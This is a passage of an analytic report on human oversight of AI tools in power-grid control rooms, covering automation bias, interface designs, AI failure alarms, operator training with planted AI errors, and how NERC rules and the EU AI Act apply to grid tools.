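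This design would let an operator test a suspicion. In the four-line example, an operator who noticed the 180-megawatt reading could remove a line from the model and ask the AI to recalculate. The model would then predict 180 megawatts now, which matches the meter, and 540 on the last remaining line after the proposed switching and one further loss. That result would give an operator who had only a vague doubt a good reason to stop. But an operator who had not noticed the reading would have no reason to ask, and one who had helped build a plan might be less inclined to doubt it.

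Koster and colleagues present a design but no performance data. In Koster's thesis, two TenneT experts reviewed mock-ups, but active operators could not take part because of staff shortages and their schedules. The experts liked that they could follow how well a plan held up as forecasts changed. The lead engineer questioned how much operators should steer the search, arguing that an optimiser should ideally do the job by itself once someone has set the right limits.

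Steering a plan through several versions only takes time if the limits and data are right, but it gives the operator more chances to notice something odd if they are wrong. Finding out whether that benefit justifies the extra work would require a test with wrong data.

### Showing what automation is doing

Engineers often recommend transparency as a remedy for misplaced trust, but they use the word in two opposite senses. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that in fields such as mobile communications, a transparent system is one that users do not notice. Human-factors researchers mean a system whose workings users can see, so a grid company that orders "transparent" AI could get either kind.

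Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the danger of hidden automation. The aircraft's MCAS software could automatically push the nose down, and its developers had deliberately kept it in the background. In the crashes of 2018 and 2019, MCAS acted on false sensor readings. A grid tool working from a wrong line status would have much the same problem, and an operator who did not know what the tool was doing would struggle to find the cause.

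Showing crews what automation is doing has helped them in some tests. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, human performance appeared to improve when displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, they did not find the same benefit from separate displays for automation that carried out operating procedures.

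The first two experiments give some reason to expect that displays of older grid automation will help operators, such as a display showing that a remedial action scheme is armed and what would trigger it. An AI that plans a sequence of switching steps is more like the procedure software, because its display has more to show and the operator has to follow a line of reasoning as well as the state of a device. The third experiment used different displays from the first two, so we can't tell whether the type of automation or the screen design removed the benefit.

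Results from other fields are similarly mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on a US military framework for showing what automated agents are doing and why. Performance and trust sometimes improved, but the effects were mostly weak on workload and small or absent on situation awareness. The displays differed so much between experiments that it is hard to say how much the framework contributed.

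Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people used AI advice to judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, so the effect could be smaller among experienced operators, but there is no good reason to assume it would disappear.

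The four-line example shows how this could happen on a grid. The AI could explain that its plan would keep every line below its limit, even after another failure. The arithmetic is correct for a grid with four lines in service. An operator who followed the arithmetic carefully might become more confident in a dangerous plan.

A list of the plan's assumptions would be more useful. For example, the screen could show that the AI assumed all four lines were in service, and when a separate measurement last confirmed each one. An operator who saw an old time stamp might then call the substation to check that line.

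### Warnings when the AI is unsure

If an AI reliably warned operators when it could not handle a situation, they would not have to check everything equally closely. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested how well AI agents could give such warnings. The agents ran a simulated grid by themselves for a week at a time, while an opponent program disconnected a line about once a day. When an agent had low confidence in its actions, it could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid.

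The scoring favoured alarms that gave an operator time to study the problem. The ideal was 35 minutes before a failure. Alarms in the last ten minutes were too late, and those more than an hour ahead were too early. Marot and colleagues give the score for an alarm t minutes ahead as

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. An agent that failed without a valid warning lost 200 points, while one that avoided failure received the full 100. The scores in the published results actually fit a more lenient formula, with the fraction |35 − t| / 25 squared. Under that version, a warning 20 minutes ahead in the right area earns 64 points instead of 40.

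To discourage constant alarms, the competition treated the operator's attention as a budget of at most three points. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent could therefore send three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait about 16 hours to send another. If it used all three on minor problems, it could not warn about a serious one during that wait.

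The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In the winner's other three failures, its best alarm came only ten minutes ahead. The scores imply that only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, so an operator who responded to the others would often have started looking in the wrong place.

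The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it kept the grid running, and warned about five failures in time. Some of the other alarms may have been sensible warnings about problems that the agent then solved, but each would still have interrupted the operator.

Marot and colleagues also found that failures of a more capable agent were harder to predict. A simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when the agent did nothing, but in only 10 when the agent searched for remedies. Adding a simulation of possible further losses increased these figures to 21 and 13. Because a better agent solves the obvious problems, its remaining failures have less obvious causes. A company would therefore have to test its warnings again whenever it upgraded the AI.

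No operators took part in the competition, which represented them only by the attention budget, so it can't show whether a person could understand the problem and find a better solution in 35 minutes. The agents also controlled the grid directly, while most grid tools only recommend actions.

Another approach is to have a second model predict when the first will fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) used about 40,000 failures from three AI agents to train and test such models. The models were designed to detect failures up to 25 minutes ahead and classified whether one was imminent with 87 per cent accuracy.

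Even with that accuracy, if a model ran every five minutes and wrongly predicted failure in 13 per cent of healthy cases, it would produce about 37 false alarms a day. Operators could require stronger evidence before the alarm sounded, but they would then miss more real failures. The right balance depends on how often the AI fails in normal use, which can't be estimated from a collection of failed runs alone.

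Neither kind of warning would likely help in the four-line example, because the AI's data show a healthy grid and a second model would probably use the same data. These warnings are better suited to detecting unfamiliar conditions than false measurements that look familiar.

### Displays built around physical limits

False data often conflict with basic physics, and a display can make that conflict visible. Ecological displays, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for complex industrial systems, show the physical relations between measurements as well as the measurements. A normal screen might list the water entering a tank, the water leaving it and the water level as three numbers. An ecological display would show all three in one diagram, so the operator could see when the level was falling while more water was entering than leaving.

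For the four parallel lines, the display could stack the flow on each line in one bar, next to a second bar showing the total power arriving at the other end. Suppose a separate meter measures that total as 540 megawatts. If only one line has a reading and the display uses it for all four identical lines, the stacked bar reaches 720 megawatts. The operator would see the 180-megawatt gap without first having to suspect an error.

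The gap would also help the operator narrow down the cause. The total flow is 540 megawatts, not 720, so either the line meter is wrong or fewer than four lines are in service. The operator would have to call the substation to find out which. The display would help only if the 540-megawatt total were measured, because a total calculated from the faulty network model could hide the conflict.

Experienced operators already do similar calculations in their heads. Showing them on screen would help newer operators and make the check less dependent on someone having time to do it. Investigators recommended a similar aid after the Spanish blackout, a live display of reactive power reserves that would show how close the grid is to a physical limit.

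There is some evidence from control rooms that ecological displays help operators. In 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues reported testing them with licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. When no procedure covered the event, operators had better situation awareness with the ecological displays than with traditional or more modern conventional ones, mainly while detecting the problem. The ecological displays gave no clear advantage when a procedure was available, and operators using them sometimes scored worse on individual measures.

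In 2007, Greg Jamieson tested ecological displays, which show the physical relations in a process, with professional petrochemical operators in a process simulator. Operators generally performed better with ecological displays that also included task-specific information than with their conventional displays. This suggests that a grid company should add physical relations to the screens operators need for their work rather than replace those screens.

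The evidence for using ecological displays on grids is promising but indirect. The nuclear displays helped in situations that procedures didn't cover, and procedures are unlikely to cover wrong AI advice either. But these experiments involved trouble in the plant rather than bad advice from a tool. With a similar display, grid operators might notice a conflict with the advice, or they might trust the advice and assume a meter is faulty.

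### Asking for the operator's view first

Asking operators for their own solution before showing the AI's could help them catch errors and stay in practice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues include a similar idea, which they call animation, in their framework for AI in critical infrastructure. The interface requires the person to reflect or contribute something instead of only receiving advice. They describe it as a way to support human learning but do not test it.

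The best evidence comes from tasks simpler than grid control. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that pushed people to think, for example by asking for a decision before showing the AI's answer. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. A grid company that chooses an interface mainly for its usability score might therefore reject the one that best prevents errors.

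This order also had an advantage in the time-pressure experiments described earlier. But the West Point experiment suggested that people who commit to an answer may then stick to it. Operators could end up accepting fewer wrong recommendations but rejecting more correct ones, so a test of the design has to count both kinds of error.

Forming a view also takes time. Suppose a tool makes 20 recommendations a day, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and operators spend three minutes forming a view on each, or an hour a day in total. If this raised the share of errors they caught from 36 to 60 per cent, they would catch one more error about every 21 days, for about 21 hours of work. That could be well worth the time if the error might cause a blackout, but not if it would only lead to some unnecessary switching.

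A company could limit the time spent on full assessments by asking for them only when a recommendation affected critical lines and there was time to think. Day-ahead planning would be a good place to start. In Koster and colleagues' real-time design, the search alone may take nearly five minutes, so adding a full assessment could delay an urgent remedy.

For other recommendations, a single question might be enough. Before showing the plan to open one of the four lines, the software could ask the operator to read a line's meter and enter the flow. If the operator entered 180 and the model predicted 135, the software could point out the difference and hold back the plan. This would take seconds, and the operator would not need to know what the flow should be. It would work only if the operator read the number from the meter itself, because a screen that got it from the AI's model would also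 show 135.

### AI4REALNET's grid work in 2026

AI4REALNET, the European project that also works on railway assistants, is combining several of these ideas. *AINETUS*, a presentation of the project's open-source software by its coordinator, Bessa, lists agents that propose remedies, predictions of AI failure, estimates of uncertainty and a dashboard of explanations. Operators would use them through an interface called InteractiveAI. The project planned to integrate the parts on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and release further versions in September 2026 and March 2027.

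LF Energy, the foundation that hosts the software, lists it on the project page *AINETUS* as a sandbox project, an early stage of development. The page describes uncertainty estimates and explanations as essential for earning operators' trust. The evidence above gives reason for caution, because more trust would be harmful if operators also accepted more wrong recommendations.

Few results are available yet on how operators perform with these tools. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project up to September 2025, describes 62 indicators, 12 test scenarios, and methods for measuring workload and trust, but reports no results from grid operators. Koster and colleagues have not yet tested the performance of their two-way design, the project's main published work on grid interfaces from 2026.

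The project already simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI copes. Researchers could use the same simulator to give the AI a wrong line status, leave the correct reading on another screen, and count how many operators reject the resulting plan. Repeating the test with each interface and mixing in correct plans would show which design helps operators tell correct plans from flawed ones.

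## Training that keeps operators competent

A good display can show an operator the reading that contradicts an AI tool, but the operator still has to look at it, believe it and know what to do instead. Operators already train for storms, equipment failures and blackouts, but grid training rules don't yet require them to practise disagreeing with software that is nearly always right.

### What the rules require now

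In North America, grid operators pass an exam to get a certificate from NERC and renew it every three years by taking approved courses. Under the rules of the early 2020s, renewal took 140 to 200 hours, depending on the type of certificate. Only 30 of those hours, or about ten a year, had to involve simulation.

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* standard, PER-005-2, requires each company to list the real-time tasks its operators perform, train them for those tasks, and review the list and the training every year. The company must verify "at least once" that each operator can do each assigned task. If a task is new or has changed, the company has six months to verify that its operators can do it. An operator who has shown once that they can restore a substation may therefore never have to show it again under this rule, although many companies probably test more often.

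PER-005-2 requires only some companies to provide emergency training with a simulator or similar technology, mainly those that control equipment whose limits protect a whole interconnected region. It sets no minimum number of hours. *Bulk Electric System Restoration II*, 360training's advertisement for an online course, still says operators need 32 hours of emergency training a year, a figure from an earlier version of the standard.

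Under the six-month rule, a company that decides a new AI tool changes a task has to check its operators again, though they may have been using the tool for months by then. But the company writes its own task list, so it could also decide that nothing has changed. A company that took AI errors seriously could add "reject an unsafe recommendation" to the list, and would then have to verify that every operator can do it. NERC advises companies to set measurable standards for each task, such as speed or accuracy. For this task, an operator might have to name, within five minutes, the reading that contradicts the recommendation.

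The rules are weaker for support staff, including those who coordinate the next day's outages. Companies must train them in how their work affects the operators' tasks, but PER-005-2 doesn't require anyone to verify what they can do. The reviewers who use Genie probably fall into this group.

A 2017 EU regulation on system operation requires each transmission system operator to train and certify its control-room staff. Certificates last at most five years. Training must take place partly on the job and partly in a simulated control room, but the regulation sets no minimum or maximum number of hours and leaves the content of the exam largely to the company.

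Nuclear operators have to prove their skill much more often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to pass an operating test every year, usually in a simulator, and a written exam every two years. They must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who works fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking the controls again.

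| | North American grids | EU grids | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of certificate or licence | 3 years | Up to 5 years | 6 years |
| Repeated test of performance | Not in PER-005-2 | Left to the company | Every year |
| Minimum time on shift | None | Left to the company | 5 or 7 shifts a quarter |

Grids could copy the yearly performance test more easily than any other part of the nuclear system. It would reveal fading skill, which counting course hours does not. But the nuclear test usually has operators deal with a fault in the plant, so passing it is little evidence of how they would handle wrong advice.

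### Practice with tools that fail

Warning operators that a tool can fail takes almost no effort, so practice with failures is worthwhile only if it achieves more than a warning. Bahner and colleagues compared the two in their experiment on missed alarms, which used the AutoCAMS spacecraft simulation. They warned all the student participants that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to check it. About half the students also practiced with failures, as the aid stayed silent during two of ten training faults. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how many they had detected.

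In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Failure in the test | Students with a warning only | Students who had also practised |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

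The warning alone did very little to prepare students for the first missed fault. After that fault, they did about as well as the students who had practised, so one real failure apparently taught them what the others had learned from practice. On a grid, the first real failure could cause a blackout, which is a good reason to let operators experience a failure in a simulator first.

The students who had practised also checked the system more when nothing seemed wrong, a habit operators need when an alarm tool stops giving alarms. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

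But practice with missed faults did not make students less likely to follow the aid's wrong diagnosis. Even the students without practice had seen the aid miss two faults in the test before it gave that diagnosis, yet about three quarters of all the students followed it.

The reverse also seems to be true. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed students to wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they didn't check the system any more often when the aid reported no fault. Both experiments were small, with about 24 students each, but their results are consistent. A company that drills its operators only on bad switching advice therefore can't count on them to notice a frozen alarm system.

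In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students, half of whom saw a diagnostic aid make a mistake at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before making a final mistake. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier mistake (4.5 per cent) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20 per cent).

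This is encouraging, though an exact test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the effect could be much smaller than it looks. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early mistake opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed to check the correct diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and did not take significantly longer. But their trust in the aid fell sharply and never recovered to the other group's level. If operators see too many failures in drills, they may start rejecting good advice.

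*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the results above if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students with a recent failure in mind still followed wrong advice. The review is right that a company shouldn't rely on training alone, but cutting the number of operators who follow wrong advice from nine in 44 to two in 44 would be a large improvement.

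Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts. The students' last failure was at most a few hours before the final test, but an operator might go months between a drill and the next wrong recommendation. The students were also new to the system, and experienced operators could respond differently.

Predictable drills are another problem. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported that airline pilots in a simulator responded well to emergencies presented the way they had practised them, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. A grid company that always planted a wrong line status in the last half hour of a drill would mostly teach operators to expect one then.

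### Which refreshers work

Operators who find an error also need to remember what to do about it. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum compared ways of refreshing the skill of starting up a simulated plant that separates waste water into purified water and gas. The operator has a few minutes to set valves and heaters in the right order.

Frank and Kluge (2018) trained 240 students to start the plant in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, with 80 students on each of three versions of the task. One version had 13 steps in a fixed order. In another, the last few steps depended on which of two temperatures had passed its limit. The third included a second procedure to carry out at the same time. Training took two hours in the first week. In the second week, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour, and in the third week everyone started the plant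 without help.

There were three kinds of refresher. Students in the practice group started the plant four times with the manual beside them. Those in the test group started it once, from memory, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The rehearsal group put the steps in order, looked for mistakes in a written procedure and answered questions about the controls, all without using the simulated plant.

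| Mistakes in the third week, as a share of the possible total | Practice | Test | Rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Steps that depend on a condition | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two procedures at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Practice roughly halved the number of mistakes in all three versions. Across the versions, practice was significantly better than the test, and the test was no better than rehearsal. Part of practice's advantage may be due to the practice group starting the plant four times and the test group only once.

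Rehearsal did worst when the steps depended on a condition. Students in that group could produce about 350 litres by the end of training, but averaged less than one litre in the third week. Nearly all of them had failed to start the plant properly. Much of grid operation also depends on conditions. For example, the right response to low voltage depends on its cause. A written exercise would be a risky substitute for simulator time on such tasks.

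The students also had to check a tank level every 50 seconds. In the third week, the rehearsal groups made fewer than a tenth of these checks. Some had neglected the checks in training too, but the result suggests that remembering a procedure does not maintain the habit of checking other things while carrying it out.

Frank and Kluge conclude that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time than practice. That could make sense in a factory where a mistake wastes some product. In a control room, practice is the better choice based on the figures, because a wrong switching step can cost far more than an extra half hour in a simulator.

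Two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, reported in *Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014), help explain why written refreshers disappoint. Practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill. Mental rehearsal and written tests preserved people's knowledge of the procedure, but their ability to carry it out declined moderately. An online course with a final quiz probably has a similar effect, so an operator could complete all the required hours and still be slow at the console.

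These experiments lasted weeks and tested novices on procedures they already knew, whereas catching an AI error means noticing that the usual procedure doesn't apply. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues reviewed the wider research in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) and found that researchers still know little about which refreshers work in highly automated jobs. Klostermann told Ruhr University Bochum (2022) that even watching a video can bring a skill back, but less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises. A company short of simulator time might therefore give more of it to newer operators.

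*What should I do now?* reports two small studies of training in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people practised teamwork in three short sessions on the job, and then used more of the behaviour they had practised. The teamwork study compared people with their own earlier behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing that researchers were watching.

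### How often to practise

Companies can make a rough estimate of how often to hold refreshers from *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the meta-analysis that found that half the gain in accuracy from training disappears in about 6.5 months. Suppose, as before, that training raises an operator's chance of recognising an error from 50 to 80 per cent. If the gain keeps halving every 6.5 months and each refresher restores it fully, the operator's chance would be:

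| Refreshers per year | Average over the year | Just before the next refresher |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 58% |
| Two | 72% | 66% |
| Four | 76% | 72% |

Going from one session to two adds about five percentage points to the average, and two more sessions add another three to four points. The second session is more worthwhile than the fourth, unless an error could have very serious consequences. The meta-analysis covered skills with a physical component, so the rate for recognising errors could be higher or lower.

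It also warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test, and trainers should do the same. An operator who fumbles the first exercise of the day and does the next three perfectly has relearned the skill, but in a real emergency they would have had only the first attempt.

A fixed training schedule will be too frequent for some operators and too rare for others. Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, looked for ways to measure skill decay in individual controllers, so that each could train when they needed to. They had five military controllers carry out two tasks in a simulator. The study can help develop a method, but five participants are too few to set a training schedule for anyone else.

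### Regular work without the AI

A company could also help operators keep their skills by switching off an AI tool for some shifts or decisions, so that they solve ordinary problems themselves. No experiment seems to have tested this in a control room, but there are reasons to expect it to help. Manzey and colleagues found that students who had used the most automated aid in the study had some difficulty when they went back to working without one.

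Aviation offers a clue about which skills operators should practise. Since 2013, US regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. But in a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots had mostly kept their ability to handle the controls, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually did, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. For grids, this suggests that operators need to practise working out which switching would help and whether the readings make sense, rather than clicking through a switching sequence by hand.

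The cost of practising without AI depends on which tools the company switches off. If an AI tool's switching plans saved a hypothetical company €10,000 a day compared with the plans its operators would make alone, working without the tool for one day a month would cost €120,000 a year. A company that uses such a tool could calculate its real cost by comparing past plans.

Asking operators for their own plan before showing them the AI's would avoid most of that cost. They could still adopt the better of the two, so the company would pay only for the extra time.

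The same idea could work for outage requests. If reviewers read 25 of each night's roughly 500 requests before seeing Genie's report, they would cover about 9,000 a year. If one request in 1,000 had a problem that Genie misses, the sample would contain about nine such requests. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about four hours of staff time a day, but reviewers would get practice and the company would get an estimate of how often Genie misses a problem.

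By working unaided on quiet days, operators learn what normal flows look like, which helps them recognise a strange one. But as Bainbridge pointed out, people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and routine work doesn't prepare them to handle a voltage collapse. They should practise such emergencies in a simulator, because nobody should switch off a useful tool during a real storm for practice.

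### Teaching where a tool fails

Operators who know where a tool tends to fail can focus their checks there. In the earlier example, a tool was right 99 per cent of the time in normal conditions but only 70 per cent of the time in storms. Out of 2,000 recommendations, 100 would come in storms, and 30 of those would be wrong, along with 19 of the other 1,900. An operator who checked only the storm recommendations would review 5 per cent of the total and cover 61 per cent of the errors. Checking the same number at random would cover about 5 per cent.

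Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which tested the ACAT tool, is developing training of this kind. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes the programme, which uses the laboratory's simulated control room. In one planned exercise, trainees get a sample of the data a model learned from. They separate the cases it classified correctly from the ones it got wrong and note what the cases in each group have in common.

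For a switching tool, an operator might sort 30 past recommendations and notice that most of the bad ones came within an hour of an unplanned outage. The operator would then learn to check line status first after a trip. Other planned modules cover the basics of AI and how to judge a model's performance, its data and how well it works in unusual conditions. None of these modules has results yet.

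The sorting exercise needs enough errors to learn from. If a tool has made only five known mistakes, trainees may find a meaningless pattern, such as three of them happening on Tuesdays. The lessons also go out of date. When Marot and colleagues tested agents on a simulated grid, the more capable agent's failures were harder to predict, so an upgrade could remove the errors operators know about and leave those they don't. Operators would need new examples after every major update, and trainers should tell them that the tool can also fail in ways nobody has seen.

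AI could also do some of the teaching. Picault and Goubet suggest that an agent connected to a grid company's simulation tools could help trainees explore how the grid behaves without first mastering each program. This would be useful because, as they note, experienced operators have little time to mentor newcomers. But trainees who always ask an agent to run the simulation may never learn to set one up themselves, and they will need that skill when they doubt what an agent tells them.

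### Pacific Northwest's critical-thinking course

Fallon's programme so far has results only on operators' awareness. Operators from four utilities trained in a simulator, and the trainer paused from time to time to ask them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next. One question was how they expected an automatic protection scheme to adjust as the day went on. The trainer rated their answers from 1 to 5.

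These ratings are useful because they cover real grid operators, but they depend on one trainer's judgement, and the exercises did not test AI advice. The conversations may be more informative than the scores. Fallon found that the operators moved quickly from what was happening to what they should do about it, so awareness alone didn't capture how they thought. One said, "All of the disconnects are open. That's not normal", a reaction that could expose a wrong line status. Operators also found alarms harder to manage when they rotated between workstations, and the team suggested using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file.

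The laboratory's current project is a 12-hour course in critical thinking. Operators begin with a simulated emergency and no guidance, which gives the trainers a starting point. Lessons and exercises then cover assessing the situation, drawing conclusions and choosing an action, and the course ends with a case that several operators handle together. Trainers assess whether operators found all the relevant information, drew the right conclusion and could name their own assumptions. Naming assumptions is the most relevant skill for catching AI errors. In the four-line example, an operator who said aloud "this assumes all four lines are in service" could check that assumption with one phone call.

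As of April 2026, Fallon described the course and its measures but had no results from them. The team also plans to log which displays operators open after an event and compare the sequence with an ideal one. One of its two scores covers which displays the operator opened:

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of steps that appear in both the operator's sequence and the ideal one, FP is the number of extra steps the operator took, and FN is the number they left out. The other score covers the order:

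order accuracy = L / K

K is the number of steps the two sequences share. L is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, even if other steps come in between.

Suppose the ideal sequence after a line trips is alarm list, network diagram, line flows, voltages, contingency analysis. An operator opens the alarm list, line flows, network diagram, generation display and contingency analysis. Four steps match, the generation display is extra and the voltages are missing, so content accuracy is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. The operator opens the line flows before the network diagram, so at most three of the four matching steps follow the ideal order, such as alarm list, line flows, contingency analysis. Order accuracy is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

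A trainer could use the scores to see that an operator regularly skips voltages. For AI errors, though, the scores could reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the ideal sequence for handling a recommendation is to open the plan, the network diagram and the predicted flows. An operator who opens only these scores 1.0, even if they accept a dangerous plan. A colleague who finds the error by also opening the live meter and the switching log scores 0.6, because those two steps are outside the ideal sequence. In any exercise with a planted error, the ideal sequence has to include the independent evidence.

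Display logs also leave out phone calls, and they don't show what an operator understood. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five had opened every reading they needed, so they could have had a perfect content score. An operator who opens only one correct display gets an order accuracy of 1.0, because a single step can't be out of order. Trainers would have to read the two scores together and still ask operators what they concluded.

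### A sample year for a grid control room

This programme is for a control room with 30 operators and an AI tool that recommends switching actions. "Tested" means that someone has tried the element with grid operators and measured something, "borrowed" means that the evidence or practice comes from another field, and "untested" means that there is a good argument for the element but little evidence.

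| When | What operators do | Hours a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Solve simulated faults without AI, with only the first attempt counted | 2 | Borrowed from nuclear requalification |
| February, and after a major update | Sort the tool's right and wrong recommendations | 4 | Untested |
| March, June, September, December | Drills with planted AI errors in a simulator | 12 | Borrowed from laboratory experiments with students |
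| During each drill | Answer questions about the state of the grid | Included | Tested as a measure of awareness, not as a way to improve it |
| April | Practise naming assumptions and drawing conclusions | 4 | Untested |
| May and November | Practise restoring the grid after a blackout | 8 | Borrowed from process-control experiments |
| Every month | Make their own plan before seeing the AI's | 12, during normal shifts | Untested |

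The sessions away from the desk take 30 hours a year per operator, or 900 hours for the whole room, which is about half of one full-time job. Each operator would spend 90 hours on them over three years, and much of that could count towards the training hours North American operators already need, if NERC approved the sessions for credit.

The planted errors should be used in a simulator, because on a live grid an operator might carry out the wrong switching before anyone could stop them. Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, but they can tell the screener a moment later that the threat was false.

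In each drill, operators work in pairs and the tool makes 15 recommendations. Over the year, eight of the 60 recommendations are wrong, two each because of stale data, unfamiliar conditions, an objective that leaves something out and an invented procedure step. The tool also misses four dangers. Trainers need to vary the kinds of error because practice with one kind seems to do little to help operators catch another. They should also spread the errors unevenly, with five in one drill and none in another, so that operators can't predict when the next one will come.

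To practise catching a stale line status, the trainer could recreate the four-line example, with a colleague playing the substation and answering the phone. The trainer records whether the pair looked for independent evidence, whether they realised that a line might be out, and whether they stopped the switching. These match the three probabilities in the formula for catching errors, so the company can see which step fails most often. If the pair goes ahead with the switching, the trainer gives them a few minutes to notice that the meter now reads 270, and then trips another line.

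The company should also count the good recommendations that operators reject, or a pair that rejected everything would look perfect.

Eight wrong recommendations are too few to judge one pair of operators. If a pair catches six, its true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 97 per cent, so failing them for it would be unfair and might teach them to reject more advice. The 15 pairs together see 120 wrong recommendations. If they catch 84, the true rate is likely to be roughly 61 to 78 per cent, though the range should be somewhat wider because results from the same pair are related. Operators will probably do worse on real shifts, where errors are much rarer and nobody expects a test.

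To find out whether the drills help, a company could start half its pairs in March and the other half in September, and test everyone just before the second group starts. With only seven or eight pairs in each half, the company could detect only a very large effect, so several companies would need to run the same drills and pool their results. If catch rates don't improve, trainers should be able to find the reason in their records. Pairs that never had time to open the meter need more staff or fewer recommendations rather than another drill.

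## What grid rules and AI law require of human oversight

Grid companies can plant errors in drills and count how many their operators catch, but no rule in Europe or North America appears to require this. The binding rules mostly cover who staffs the control room, what training they have and whether they can overrule the software. The most specific rules, the human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, don't apply to grid tools until 2 December 2027 and may never apply to many of them.

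### Which grid tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, optimisation or convenience don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

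The provider determines the intended purpose, so one provider could describe a switching tool as preventing blackouts and another could describe the same tool as making better use of the lines. Providers would find it harder to avoid the question of what happens when the tool fails. In the four-line example, the AI's bad advice could lead to a blackout, which can endanger people. But that happens only if an operator follows the advice and another line then fails, so a lawyer could argue that the tool itself endangers nobody.

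The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the drafts add the condition that a tool is high-risk only if the company deploying it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. National grid companies are obvious candidates for designation.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of draft examples, covers several tools that a control room might use:

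| What the tool does | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns | Yes | These are critical functions |
| Warns the control centre of an impending outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator acts |
| Detects anomalies that an operator then checks | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
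| Forecasts demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The first three rows could all describe the same alarm assistant, so a company could probably find an example to support whichever answer it preferred.

The case for exempting outage warnings is also weak. The European Commission reasons that a wrong warning doesn't create an outage. That is true of a false alarm, but a warning tool can also miss a real danger. In 2003, the absence of alarms misled FirstEnergy's operators.

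More worryingly, under these examples the operator's presence is a reason to exempt a tool. Nobody would have to show that the operator can catch the tool's errors, even though that ability matters most when the tool leaves the decision to them. But the Act's own article on oversight specifically mentions high-risk systems that give people information or recommendations to decide on, so having a person make the decision can't be enough for an exemption.

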